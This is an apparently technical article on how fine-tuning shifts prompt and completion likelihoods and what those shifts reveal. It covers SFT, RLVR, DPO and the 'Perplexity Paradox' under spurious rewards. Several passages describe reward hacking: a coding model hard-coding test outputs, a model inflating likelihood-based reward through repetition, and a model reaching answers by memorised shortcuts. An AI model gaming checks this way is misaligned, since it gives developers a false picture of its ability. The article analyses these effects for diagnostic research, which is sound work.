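# Shifts in Prompt and Completion Likelihood as Diagnostics of Language Model Training

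## Prompt likelihood, completion likelihood and the quantities built from them

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general-purpose model into an assistant or a specialist in some subject, changes those probabilities. Afterwards, the model may assign a lower probability to the questions it receives (the prompts) and a higher one to the answers it gives (the completions). Researchers track these shifts because they can be computed in a single pass over a text, without anyone grading the model's output. They also hope the shifts will reveal, during training, problems that don't show up in test scores.

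### Next-token prediction and fine-tuning

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next tokens in a vast body of text more probable. It does this by reducing the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over tokens.

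Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues in the same way on a smaller set of prompts paired with completions that the developer wants the model to reproduce. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model instead generates several completions of its own for each prompt, and an automatic check scores them. For a mathematics problem, the check compares the final answer with the known one. The update then makes the higher-scoring completions more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable.

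An automatic check can only approximate what the developer wants. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats reward as a proxy that training can over-optimise. In reward hacking, a model earns reward through a flaw in the check. For example, a coding model might write code that only returns the expected outputs for the few inputs in the test suite, instead of a program that solves the task. A shortcut is a broader notion that covers any way of reaching a right-looking answer without the intended reasoning, and the check itself may be sound. A model that recalls a memorised answer to a mathematics problem gets the answer right, so accuracy alone can't distinguish it from a model that worked the problem out.

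Memorised answers usually come from contamination, the presence of test material in earlier training data. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions available on the open web, where companies collect text to train their models. Contamination matters most here when it is combined with spurious rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines these as rewards decoupled from the quality of the reasoning. They may be random, check only the format, or deliberately favour wrong answers. If test scores rise under such a reward, the reward can't have taught the model any mathematics, so the improvement must have another source.

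### Splitting the probability of a text at the end of the prompt

Write x for the prompt and y for the completion. The chain rule of probability gives the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum splits where the prompt ends:

$$\log p(x,y) = \log p(x) + \log p(y \mid x)$$

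The first term on the right is prompt likelihood and the second is completion likelihood. One set of weights produces both, but most fine-tuning optimises only the second. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of instruction tuning on open data, writes the usual SFT loss with a switch on each token:

$$L = -\sum_{k} s_k \log p_\theta(z_k \mid z_{<k})$$

Here θ is the model's weights, z_k is the k-th token of the whole text, and s_k is 1 for a completion token and 0 for a prompt token. Practitioners call setting s_k to 0 for prompt tokens "masking the prompt". A masked token adds no term of its own to the sum, but it still influences training because it stays in the context from which the model predicts later tokens, as *CODEBLOCK* (2026) explains for its own version of the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard reason for masking: the model should learn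 to respond to a question, not to predict it, and loss on prompt tokens can lead it to memorise prompts.

Masking the prompt is conventional but not universal. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) trains on both prompt and completion, leaving out only the fixed template tokens that mark where each part begins. A prompt loss weight allows settings between these two practices. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, note that some commercial fine-tuning services let customers set this weight to a fraction between 0 and 1, and that OpenAI had recently removed the option from its own service. Interpreting a shift in prompt likelihood requires knowing the weight, because training with a weight above zero directly raises the likelihood of the training prompts, while at zero prompt likelihood changes only as a side effect of training on completions.

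In a conversation with several turns, the prompt for each later reply includes the earlier replies, which contributed to the training loss. Prompt likelihood therefore mixes text the model was trained to produce with text it received only as context, unless the researcher scores the user's turns separately.

### Perplexity, entropy and KL divergence

Raw log-likelihood falls as a text gets longer, since every extra token multiplies in another number below one. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging per token. For a prompt of n tokens and a completion of m tokens,

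$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The average inside the exponential is the model's mean surprise, in nats if the logarithm is natural. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) interprets perplexity as the number of tokens in an equally uncertain even choice, so a mean surprise of 2 nats, or a perplexity of about 7.4, corresponds to an even choice among roughly seven tokens at each step. Perplexity always falls as likelihood rises. Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities across models with different tokenisers. Fine-tuning normally leaves the tokeniser unchanged, so a model's perplexities before and after fine-tuning are fairly comparable.

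Yan and colleagues apply the second formula with only the target answer as y. This measure is narrower than completion perplexity, because a completion also includes any reasoning before the answer. It also conditions the answer on the question alone, whereas completion perplexity conditions it on that reasoning too. A model may assign "42" a low probability straight after a question and a high one after a page of working, and only the first probability is relevant to whether the model can produce the answer without the working.

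Entropy ignores which token actually came next. At each position it measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary V:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid \text{context}_t)\,\log p(v \mid \text{context}_t)$$

Researchers then average H over positions. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes perplexity as a measure of the specific tokens in a sequence and entropy as a measure of the uncertainty in the distribution behind them. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) compute entropy on both completions and prompts. They use "entropy collapse" to mean a large fall in entropy during RLVR to a very low level.

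KL divergence compares two distributions, here the trained model $p_\theta$ and the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, which is the same model before the training under study. It comes in two directions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

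The subscript on the expectation shows which model generated the text. The first direction, forward KL, needs text from the reference model, which a researcher can generate once and reuse. The second, reverse KL, needs new text from the trained model each time its weights change. As written, both formulas cover only completions and omit p(x), so prompt likelihood can, at least in principle, drift during training even if this KL divergence stays small.

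| Quantity | Positions in the average | Text required |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt perplexity | Prompt tokens | Fixed prompts |
| Completion perplexity | Completion tokens, given the prompt | Fixed completions |
| Answer perplexity | Final-answer tokens only | Fixed answers |
| Full-text perplexity | Prompt and completion tokens together | Fixed prompt–completion pairs |
| Prompt entropy | Every position in the prompt | Fixed prompts |
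| Completion entropy | Every position in the completion | Fresh samples from the model under test |
| Forward KL | Completions by the reference model | Samples drawn once, then reused |
| Reverse KL | Completions by the trained model | Fresh samples at every checkpoint |

The last column matters because a change in score means different things for fixed text and fresh samples. Scoring a fixed text is deterministic, so any change in the score comes from a change in the weights. Fresh samples add noise, and the text changes along with the model. If a researcher measures "completion perplexity" on samples the model writes at each checkpoint, the average surprise is, by definition, the model's entropy. A falling curve would then show that the model's samples had become more predictable under its own distribution, not whether the model had become better at predicting correct answers.

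### Full-text perplexity as a length-weighted mixture

Some studies report perplexity over the whole sequence. Dividing the identity above by the total number of tokens shows what that figure contains:

$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(x,y) = \frac{n}{n+m}\log \mathrm{PPL}(x) + \frac{m}{n+m}\log \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)$$

The prompt and completion each count toward full-text perplexity in proportion to their length. For example, the perplexity of a 60-token prompt might rise from 6 to 8 during training, while that of the 10-token answer after it falls from 4 to 1.5. Mean surprise per token then falls by 0.98 nats for the answer and rises by only 0.29 for the prompt. Full-text perplexity still rises, from about 5.7 to 6.3, because the prompt holds six sevenths of the tokens.

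If the prompt and its shift stay the same but the completion is 600 tokens of worked reasoning whose perplexity falls from 4 to 3.5, full-text perplexity falls from about 4.2 to 3.8 instead of rising. The prompt has still become just as improbable as in the first example, but anyone looking only at full-text perplexity would conclude that the model now predicts this material better.

A difference of a few tokens in answer length can change whether the full-text figure rises or falls. With the per-token shifts of the first example, it rises for answers of up to 17 tokens and falls for longer ones. Instruction data often have most of their tokens in the prompt. Sebastian Raschka, explaining why developers mask prompts, gives the example of a record with 1,000 prompt tokens and 50 response tokens, where about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss belong to the prompt. When reasoning models write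 long solutions to short problems, most of the tokens are in the completion instead.

Full-text perplexity can also change with completion length, even if the model predicts neither the prompt nor the completion any better. If a model's prompt perplexity stays at 6 and its completion perplexity at 4, full-text perplexity drops from 4.9 to 4.2 when its completions to a 60-token prompt grow from 60 tokens to 600. This is another reason to score fixed texts and to report prompt and completion perplexity separately.

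### How entropy and perplexity come apart

Low entropy coincides with low perplexity only when the model's confidence matches the text. Suppose that at some point in a body of text the next token is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and a model starts with exactly those probabilities. Its entropy and its average surprise at the text are both 0.61 nats.

Training then moves the model to 0.95 on A and 0.05 on B, and its entropy falls to 0.20 nats. Its surprisal falls from 0.36 to 0.05 on A but rises from 1.20 to 3.00 on B, which still comes up 30% of the time. Average surprisal therefore rises from 0.61 to 0.93, and perplexity from 1.8 to 2.5. The increase in the average, about 0.32 nats, is the forward KL divergence from the starting model. On tokens the new model samples itself, its average surprisal is 0.20, the same as its entropy, so scoring it on its own samples does not reveal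 this increase.

The model's top guess is A both before and after training, so its next-token accuracy stays at 70%. The same change to the distribution lowered entropy and raised perplexity but left accuracy unchanged.

Jin and colleagues report that prompt entropy falls during RLVR. The prompts themselves could have become either more or less probable, because entropy also falls when a model concentrates its predictions on tokens that the prompts don't contain.

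### The four combinations

When a model is compared with a reference model on the same texts, prompt likelihood and completion likelihood can each rise or fall, which gives four patterns. Each pattern has more than one possible interpretation.

| Prompt likelihood | Completion likelihood | Reading that suggests a problem | Rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model has memorised the texts, questions included | The model has learned the vocabulary and style of the subject |
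| Rises | Falls | Training put loss on the prompts, perhaps through a masking error, and the model learned to reproduce questions | The model now answers in other words, equally well, and the fixed completions no longer match its style |
| Falls | Rises | The model has formed a shortcut from the prompt to a stored answer | The model has improved at the task, and its unsupervised predictions of prompts drifted meanwhile |
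| Falls | Falls | The model is losing general language ability | The model has grown overconfident, and pays heavily for a minority of tokens while its best guesses stay the same |

The pattern in the third row has drawn the most attention. Yan and colleagues found that answer perplexity fell while full-text perplexity rose in a Qwen model trained on spurious rewards, and they interpreted this as a sign of memorised answers. In Llama and OLMo models, both perplexities rose. If the answer became more probable and the full text less so, some other part of the text must have become less probable. We can conclude that this part is the prompt only if the scored text contains nothing but the prompt and answer. If there is a written solution between them, the solution could account for the rise in full-text perplexity.

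The alternative interpretation in that row is hard to rule out from likelihoods alone, because ordinary successful training could produce the same pattern. Masked training directly increases the likelihood of completions but places no direct constraint on prompts. Distinguishing the two interpretations requires evidence from outside the table, such as the same measurement on questions too recent for the model to have memorised.

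A rise in completion likelihood doesn't by itself show that a model has improved. Jin and colleagues found that after RLVR a model gave higher probability to both its correct and incorrect responses, and that the gap between them narrowed. A researcher who scores only correct completions would miss this narrowing.

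## How each training method moves the two likelihoods

A model predicts prompts and completions with the same weights, so training on completions can change the likelihood of prompts even when the loss excludes them. A short calculation gives the direction and approximate size of this change for SFT, RLVR and preference training.

### The effect of one update on a prompt

The gradient of a log-probability, written ∇ log p, is a list with one number for each weight in the model: the rate at which the log-probability would rise if that weight increased. Suppose a training step of size η uses several completions and gives the i-th one a multiplier w_i. The step moves the model's weights θ by

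$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_i w_i\, \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

If the step is small, log p(x) changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with that movement (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). Substituting the first line gives

$$\Delta \log p(x) \approx \eta \sum_i w_i\, \big\langle \nabla \log p(x),\ \nabla \log p(y_i \mid x_i) \big\rangle$$

In SFT every w_i is 1. In RLVR w_i is the advantage, the completion's reward relative to the rewards of the other samples for the same prompt. It is positive for better-than-average completions and negative for worse ones.

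The inner product is positive if the weight changes that raise the completion's likelihood also raise the prompt's, and negative if they lower it. For example, in a toy model with two weights, the prompt's gradient might be (2, −1) and the gradients of two completions, A and B, might be (1, 3) and (3, 1). The inner products with the prompt are then −1 for A and 5 for B. SFT on both completions gives a total of 4, so the prompt becomes more probable. If RLVR instead assigns A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1, the total is −6 and the prompt becomes less probable. Both methods still move the completions as intended, since SFT makes A and B more probable, while RLVR makes A more probable and B less probable.

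*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) derives a token-by-token version of this formula and treats the inner products as the model's measure of similarity between two inputs. In its warm-up example, a small network learns to classify handwritten digits. Training on images of a 4 also raises the probability that the network answers "4" when shown a 9, because the two digits look alike. The paper then tracks how training on one response changes the probability of others. The same calculation applies to the probability of a prompt.

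The formula describes one small step of plain gradient descent. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's update, and a training run takes thousands of steps, during which the gradients change. So the formula explains why prompt likelihoods change but can't predict their final values.

There is some reason to expect training to lower prompt likelihood. For text sampled from the reference model, the reference model itself gives the highest average log-likelihood, so any training that changes its distribution over whole texts must lower that average. Real prompts aren't samples from the model, but a well-trained base model predicts ordinary writing about as well as its weights allow, so most changes to those weights will make ordinary writing less probable. The likelihood of prompts in an unfamiliar format has more room to rise.

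### The KL penalty covers only completions

Many reinforcement learning methods subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) writes the standard penalty as a multiple of the reverse KL divergence, which does not include p(x).

The penalty affects prompts indirectly. Its gradient is a weighted sum of completion gradients, so it only changes the multipliers w_i in the formula above. Where this pulls the model's predictions of the completions back towards the reference model's, it may pull its predictions of the prompt back too, or push them further away. At the start of training the two models are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero. Keeping the predictions of the prompt close to the reference model's requires a penalty on those predictions themselves.

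Increasing the ordinary penalty is a poor substitute. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* reports adding a KL term during SFT of Llama-2-7B on LIMA, a set of about 1,000 curated examples. Average performance on 18 standard language tasks returned almost to the base model's level. But the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests answers to open-ended requests, dropped from 2.58% to 0.06%, so the model had mostly stopped learning to follow instructions.

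### SFT with masked prompts

Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, measured the average log-probability per token of prompts and responses from Tülu-v2, a broad instruction dataset, before and after fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. After ordinary SFT with masked prompts, the prompts were less probable. The probability of the responses barely changed, except in Mistral. Two smaller Llama models showed similar trends.

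The tokens outside the loss moved more than the tokens inside it, perhaps partly because the base models already gave the responses higher probabilities than the prompts, which left the responses less room to rise. An average over tokens can also hide large changes at a few positions, such as the opening words that set the style of an answer. Chatterjee and colleagues suspect that the decline in prompt modelling harms the model's comprehension of instructions, but they did not test this separately from the other effects of the loss. The measurement used training examples, so it doesn't show how the likelihood of unseen prompts changed.

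### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that fine-tuning on one narrow subject changes how a model processes unrelated text, so the side effect extends beyond prompts that resemble the training data. They studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects such as false facts about baking, risky financial advice and a love of cats. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text through each model and its original version, then averaged the difference in internal activations over the first few tokens.

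That average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. When it was translated into tokens, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the training data, depending on the model. A GPT-5 agent that was given the readouts and could ask the models five questions identified the broad subject in 91% of cases, compared with 39% for an agent with fifty questions but no readouts.

In three models trained on false facts, Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations that lay along the average difference with its value from the original model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three. On pretraining text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models, which means that the trace had been making unrelated text less probable. In the Gemma model it rose slightly, by no more than when they replaced other directions as a control. They interpret the trace as overfitting.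 Since every training document shares a subject, the model can reduce its loss by favouring that subject whatever the input.

A constant bias of this kind would lower the likelihood of most prompts. But it probably doesn't explain what Chatterjee and colleagues saw, because Tülu-v2 covers many subjects, and Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat tuning. Adding even one pretraining sample for every ten fine-tuning samples weakened the trace substantially, although the Llama model then learned the false facts less well. So a narrow dataset is likely to cause more prompt drift than a varied one, even if both train the model as intended.

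### SFT with a loss on the prompt

Putting loss on the prompt removes much of the uncertainty about its direction. Chatterjee and colleagues use separate weights for the two parts:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Big[\lambda_p \log p(x_i) + \lambda_r \log p(y_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

N is the number of tokens with nonzero weight, and masked SFT is the case λ_p = 0, λ_r = 1. When λ_p is above zero, the change in each training prompt's log-probability includes the squared length of the prompt's own gradient. This term is never negative, so it pushes the prompt's probability up regardless of the completions. In the measurements, the Llama and Gemma models' prompts became more probable and ended up close to the responses in probability. The responses stayed about as probable as under masking or became slightly less so. Mistral's prompts hardly changed in probability because its best setting gave the prompt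 zero weight.

Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models, using 35 pairs of prompt and completion loss weights for each of 15 combinations of model and dataset. Masked SFT never had the best average score over five benchmarks, and the best pair beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure overstates the method's advantage, because it compares the best of 35 settings with one fixed setting, on the same benchmarks used to choose the best. More surprisingly, training only on the prompts in Tülu-v2 (λ_r = 0) improved the base models on every benchmark except AlpacaEval. Thus, because the two share parameters, training on prompts affects completions as well as the reverse.

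Two earlier studies found that loss on the prompt helps mainly when completions are short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko tried ten prompt loss weights on two Llama models and three datasets. The weight made a statistically significant difference only on the dataset where completions averaged about a twelfth of the prompt's length, and they estimated the best weight there to be about 0.24. They had built that dataset largely by reversing examples, so that the model had to predict the original instruction from its answer. Many of the completions were therefore instructions, and this, as well as their length, may have contributed to the result.

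Their follow-up measurements don't support OpenAI's old explanation for its default prompt-loss weight of 0.01, that a little loss on the prompt stabilises training. Small prompt-loss weights made the training loss more erratic. They also left the model's parameters closer to their pretrained values, which should limit drift of every kind. With prompt-loss weights above about 0.1, the model reproduced fewer of its training completions.

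*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* compared completion loss for Llama-2-7B trained on LIMA with and without loss on the prompt. Including prompt loss led to a higher average loss on the training completions (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower one on completions from Tülu-v2, which the model had not trained on (1.17 against 1.32). A smaller rise in the likelihood of training completions can therefore be a good sign, but researchers need held-out completions to tell whether it is.

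Chatterjee and colleagues report the opposite relationship with length. In their data, the optimal prompt weight tended to be higher when completions were longer relative to prompts. But their rank correlation of 0.5 comes from only three datasets, and a random ordering of three items would produce a value at least that high half the time, so the earlier finding has better support.

### RLVR

In the simplest versions of RLVR, the advantages of all the samples for one prompt add up to zero. Suppose eight sampled solutions to a problem all use the same stock phrases, and making those phrases more probable would lower the prompt's likelihood by the same amount for each solution. SFT on the eight solutions would add these effects together, but in RLVR they cancel, and the prompt's likelihood changes only because of differences between the rewarded solutions and the others. If every solution earns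 the same reward, there is no update.

Tomihari's analysis suggests one way prompts could still drift. A language model turns each context into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer converts the features into probabilities for the next token. In the two models Tomihari examined, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-3B, features from different samples pointed in broadly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66 (1 means identical directions). If the features of two contexts never point in opposing directions, one component of the update gives its largest boost to the sampled token in every context, including contexts where that token makes no sense.

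Tomihari uses this to explain why models grow more confident in their completions. Inside a prompt, the same boost would favour words from rewarded completions over the words that come next. Completions with negative advantages have the opposite effect, and a second component of the update, which depends on how the features change, has no fixed direction. The net effect on prompts therefore has to be measured.

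How RLVR changes completion likelihood depends heavily on whose completions the researcher scores. RLVR makes the model's own rewarded samples more probable, but it doesn't necessarily do the same for correct solutions from other sources, and may make them less probable. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared rewards for success with rewards based on log-probability. Both improved the success rate, but the models trained directly for success had worse perplexity. RLVR can therefore work even when perplexity on reference answers gets worse.

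Rewarding likelihood directly can make responses worse. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a trial that added a bonus for responses the reference model found probable. The responses' average log-likelihood under that model rose from −1.50 to −0.68 per token, so their perplexity fell from about 4.5 to 2.0. The quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91, and the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. The model had learned to repeat itself, since repetition is easy to predict. The reference model's weights never changed, so the drop in perplexity came entirely from changes in the text.

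### Preference training and likelihood displacement

Preference training uses pairs of completions to the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for a pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. Only the gap matters. If the preferred completion's log-probability falls from −10 to −12 while the rejected one's falls from −11 to −20, the loss improves, even though the preferred completion is now about seven times less probable.

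*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the average log-probability of the preferred completions falls even as the loss goes down. The lost probability moves to other completions. The displacement is benign if these are as good as the preferred one, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

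The first-order formula shows when to expect it. For one pair, DPO uses a positive multiplier c on the preferred completion and −c on the rejected one. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for their gradients and apply the formula to the preferred completion instead of the prompt:

$$\Delta \log p(y^+\mid x) \approx \eta c\,\big(\lVert g^+\rVert^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle\big)$$

The preferred completion loses probability when the inner product of the two completions' gradients exceeds the squared length of the preferred completion's gradient. This can happen only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected completion's gradient is larger. Razin and colleagues derive a score of the same form, using summed internal representations instead of gradients. When they trained models on subsets of preference data with different scores, the preferred completions lost more probability on the higher-scoring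 subsets. The number of character edits between the two completions, a measure proposed in earlier work, didn't predict the loss. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected completion was often longer.

They also ran a simpler experiment with one-token answers. After a round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt from a dataset that asks a model whether it agrees with a statement. They recorded the largest fall in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

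| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", and "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", and "yes", "yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
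| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", and "maybe", "no", "never" |

The two "Yes over No" rows are benign, although one has the largest fall in the table, so the size of a fall can't distinguish benign cases from catastrophic ones. In all the catastrophic cases, the preferred and rejected tokens have similar meanings. Razin and colleagues trace this to the final layer, where each token has its own vector. The update favours tokens whose vectors align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. For "No" and "Never", the subtraction can remove much of what they share, and the remainder may align with "Yes".

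Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of answers the model had generated. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. But training lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose.

Penalising a completion can also move probability in a way that has little to do with meaning, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. Suppose four possible tokens have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and one gradient step penalises the last. With a step size of 1 on the scores used to compute the probabilities, the new values are about 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The penalised token lost less than one percentage point, but the most likely token gained nine, mostly from the second most likely, which the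 step wasn't meant to change. In their DPO runs, none of the responses they tracked became more likely, including those similar to the preferred one.

The effect is strongest when the penalised output was already improbable. DPO on answers written by other models is therefore more prone to it than training on the model's own samples. The effect can also occur in RLVR, since some of its samples are improbable too. *SPS* (2026) extends the argument from single tokens to whole sequences and describes how negative updates concentrate probability on the most likely output.

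Displacement also occurs on held-out examples. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that DPO lowered the average likelihood of both preferred and rejected completions on a test set. The paper's remedy is to multiply the rejected completion's term in the loss by a factor slightly below 1. In the formula above, this factor shrinks the inner product and leaves the squared length unchanged. The paper also reports that 71.4% of the inner products were positive for a Llama 3-8B model before preference training. Shrinking the inner product therefore helps the preferred completion in most pairs, but not all.

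With DPO-Shift's factor set to 0.95, perplexity on held-out preferred responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for plain DPO. Most of the displacement in these runs was probably benign, because plain DPO did no worse on MT-Bench, which grades answers in conversation. The Llama model scored 6.44 with the factor and 6.51 without it, and a Qwen model scored 6.875 either way. A separate comparison did favour DPO-Shift, but its judge was given the dataset's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it.

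### What to expect when training goes well

These results give a rough baseline for each method, for a run that teaches what its developer intended.

| Method | Prompt likelihood | Completion likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, prompts masked | Falls somewhat, and further on narrow data | Rises on training completions, or stays level if the model already predicted them well |
| SFT, loss on prompts | Rises | Rises less on training completions than under masking; can end higher on new ones |
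| RLVR | May drift either way | Rises for the kinds of completion that earn reward; may fall for reference solutions |
| DPO | May drift either way | The preferred completion gains on the rejected one, though both may fall |

The SFT rows come from direct measurements, but the prompt column for RLVR and DPO is derived from the formula alone. In DPO, the two completions have the same prompt and opposite multipliers, so any effect they share on the prompt's likelihood cancels, much as it does in RLVR.

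A fall in prompt likelihood is therefore normal after masked SFT. After SFT with loss on the prompts, it would be surprising and would suggest a bug in the training code or test prompts that are very different from the training prompts. For the other two methods, the direction of the change is not very informative on its own. The best comparison is a second run on data known to be clean, using the same method, data size and number of steps, because the normal amount of drift depends on all three.

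## Answer perplexity falls while text perplexity rises under spurious rewards

Training against a faulty checker ought to help only if the checker still favours correct answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, their survey of 58 studies of checker errors, express this condition as a single number. If a checker accepts a fraction ρ⁺ of incorrect answers and rejects a fraction ρ⁻ of correct ones, the average reward for a correct answer exceeds the average for an incorrect one by

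$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A coin-flip reward accepts half of all answers, right or wrong, so J is zero and the model should drift without learning. A reward given only for wrong answers has ρ⁻ = 1, which makes J negative, so the model should get worse.

Training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. True rewards raised it by 29.1 points. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts that rewards for wrong answers and for formatting alone also helped, although other model families benefited less consistently. Yan and colleagues argue that the improvement came from answers the model had already memorised, and they offer their perplexity curves as the first evidence.

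### Four checkpoints, three models and a clean benchmark

Yan and colleagues measured perplexity for a training run that rewarded the Qwen model for incorrect answers. For the starting model and the checkpoints after 50, 100 and 150 steps, they computed the perplexity of the full text and the perplexity of the answer when it directly follows the question, with no working in between. On MATH-500, answer perplexity fell steadily while full-text perplexity rose, which they call the Perplexity Paradox.

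Both perplexities rose in the two comparison models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Both of Qwen2.5's perplexities stayed high on the clean benchmark, 100 LiveMathBench questions from a May 2025 release that it could not have seen in pretraining. The paper shows the curves only as plots, without values in the text, so the size of the fall on MATH-500 is hard to compare with other results.

Full-text perplexity rose in all three models, including Llama and OLMo, which show no sign of having memorised the benchmark and did not develop the shortcut. The rise therefore can't identify a shortcut by itself. Yan and colleagues treat it as a side effect of shortcut formation and link it to over-memorisation, a pattern from supervised fine-tuning in which accuracy holds up while test perplexity climbs. Answer perplexity fell only in Qwen, so the diagnosis depends on that fall.

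### What the full text contains

Yan and colleagues give a formula for answer perplexity but none for full-text perplexity. In the abstract and conclusion, they describe the rise in full-text perplexity as a loss of "prompt-side coherence" and as rising prompt perplexity. This interpretation is sound only if the full text is the question followed directly by the answer.

In that case, full-text perplexity almost entirely measures the question. Many MATH-500 answers are a single digit. If a one-token answer follows a 60-token question and its surprisal falls by 4 nats, full-text perplexity still goes up as long as the question's mean surprisal rises by at least 0.07 nats per token, or about 7% in perplexity. So the "paradox" could be a large drop in surprisal on one token, outweighed by a very small average rise over the other sixty.

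The rise in full-text perplexity could instead come from a written solution included in the text. If the model generates that solution anew at each checkpoint, the text changes during training. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on wrong labels makes responses considerably shorter. Shorter solutions give the question more weight in the average, which can raise full-text perplexity even if the model predicts the question and the solution as well as before.

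A smaller problem comes from the prompts, which in the examples that Yan and colleagues print all include a fixed instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. If the scored text includes this instruction, it makes up a good part of each short question, and a model that has only come to assign the instruction a lower probability will look as if it has become worse at reading mathematics. Publishing the mean log-probability of the instruction, the question, any solution and the answer separately would remove all of this ambiguity without extra computation.

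### Why an answer might become more probable

The right answer can become more probable straight after the question because the model has memorized it, or because the model has learned which answers are common. Yan and colleagues print sample solutions to seven MATH-500 questions, and all seven answers are digits from 1 to 4. If training raised the probability of "2" straight after any mathematics question from 5% to 15%, the perplexity of the answer would drop from 20 to under 7 on every question whose answer is 2, without the model recalling any of them.

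A researcher could easily test this by shuffling the answers among the questions and measuring answer perplexity again. If these wrong but typical answers gain as much probability as the right ones, the model has only learned what answers look like. Yan and colleagues don't describe such a test.

The model might also work out easy answers internally, without writing any steps. One of the printed questions is to find x if 2⁸ = 4ˣ, which a model could plausibly solve this way. Training that made the model more confident in these internal calculations would lower answer perplexity on easy questions but not on hard ones.

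The LiveMathBench results don't fully exclude either possibility. Yan and colleagues emphasise that perplexity on this benchmark remained at the highest level, but a benchmark of harder questions with less predictable answers would have high perplexity whether or not the model had been trained on it. It would be more informative to compare how perplexity changed on the two benchmarks, preferably using questions matched on difficulty and on the form of the answer.

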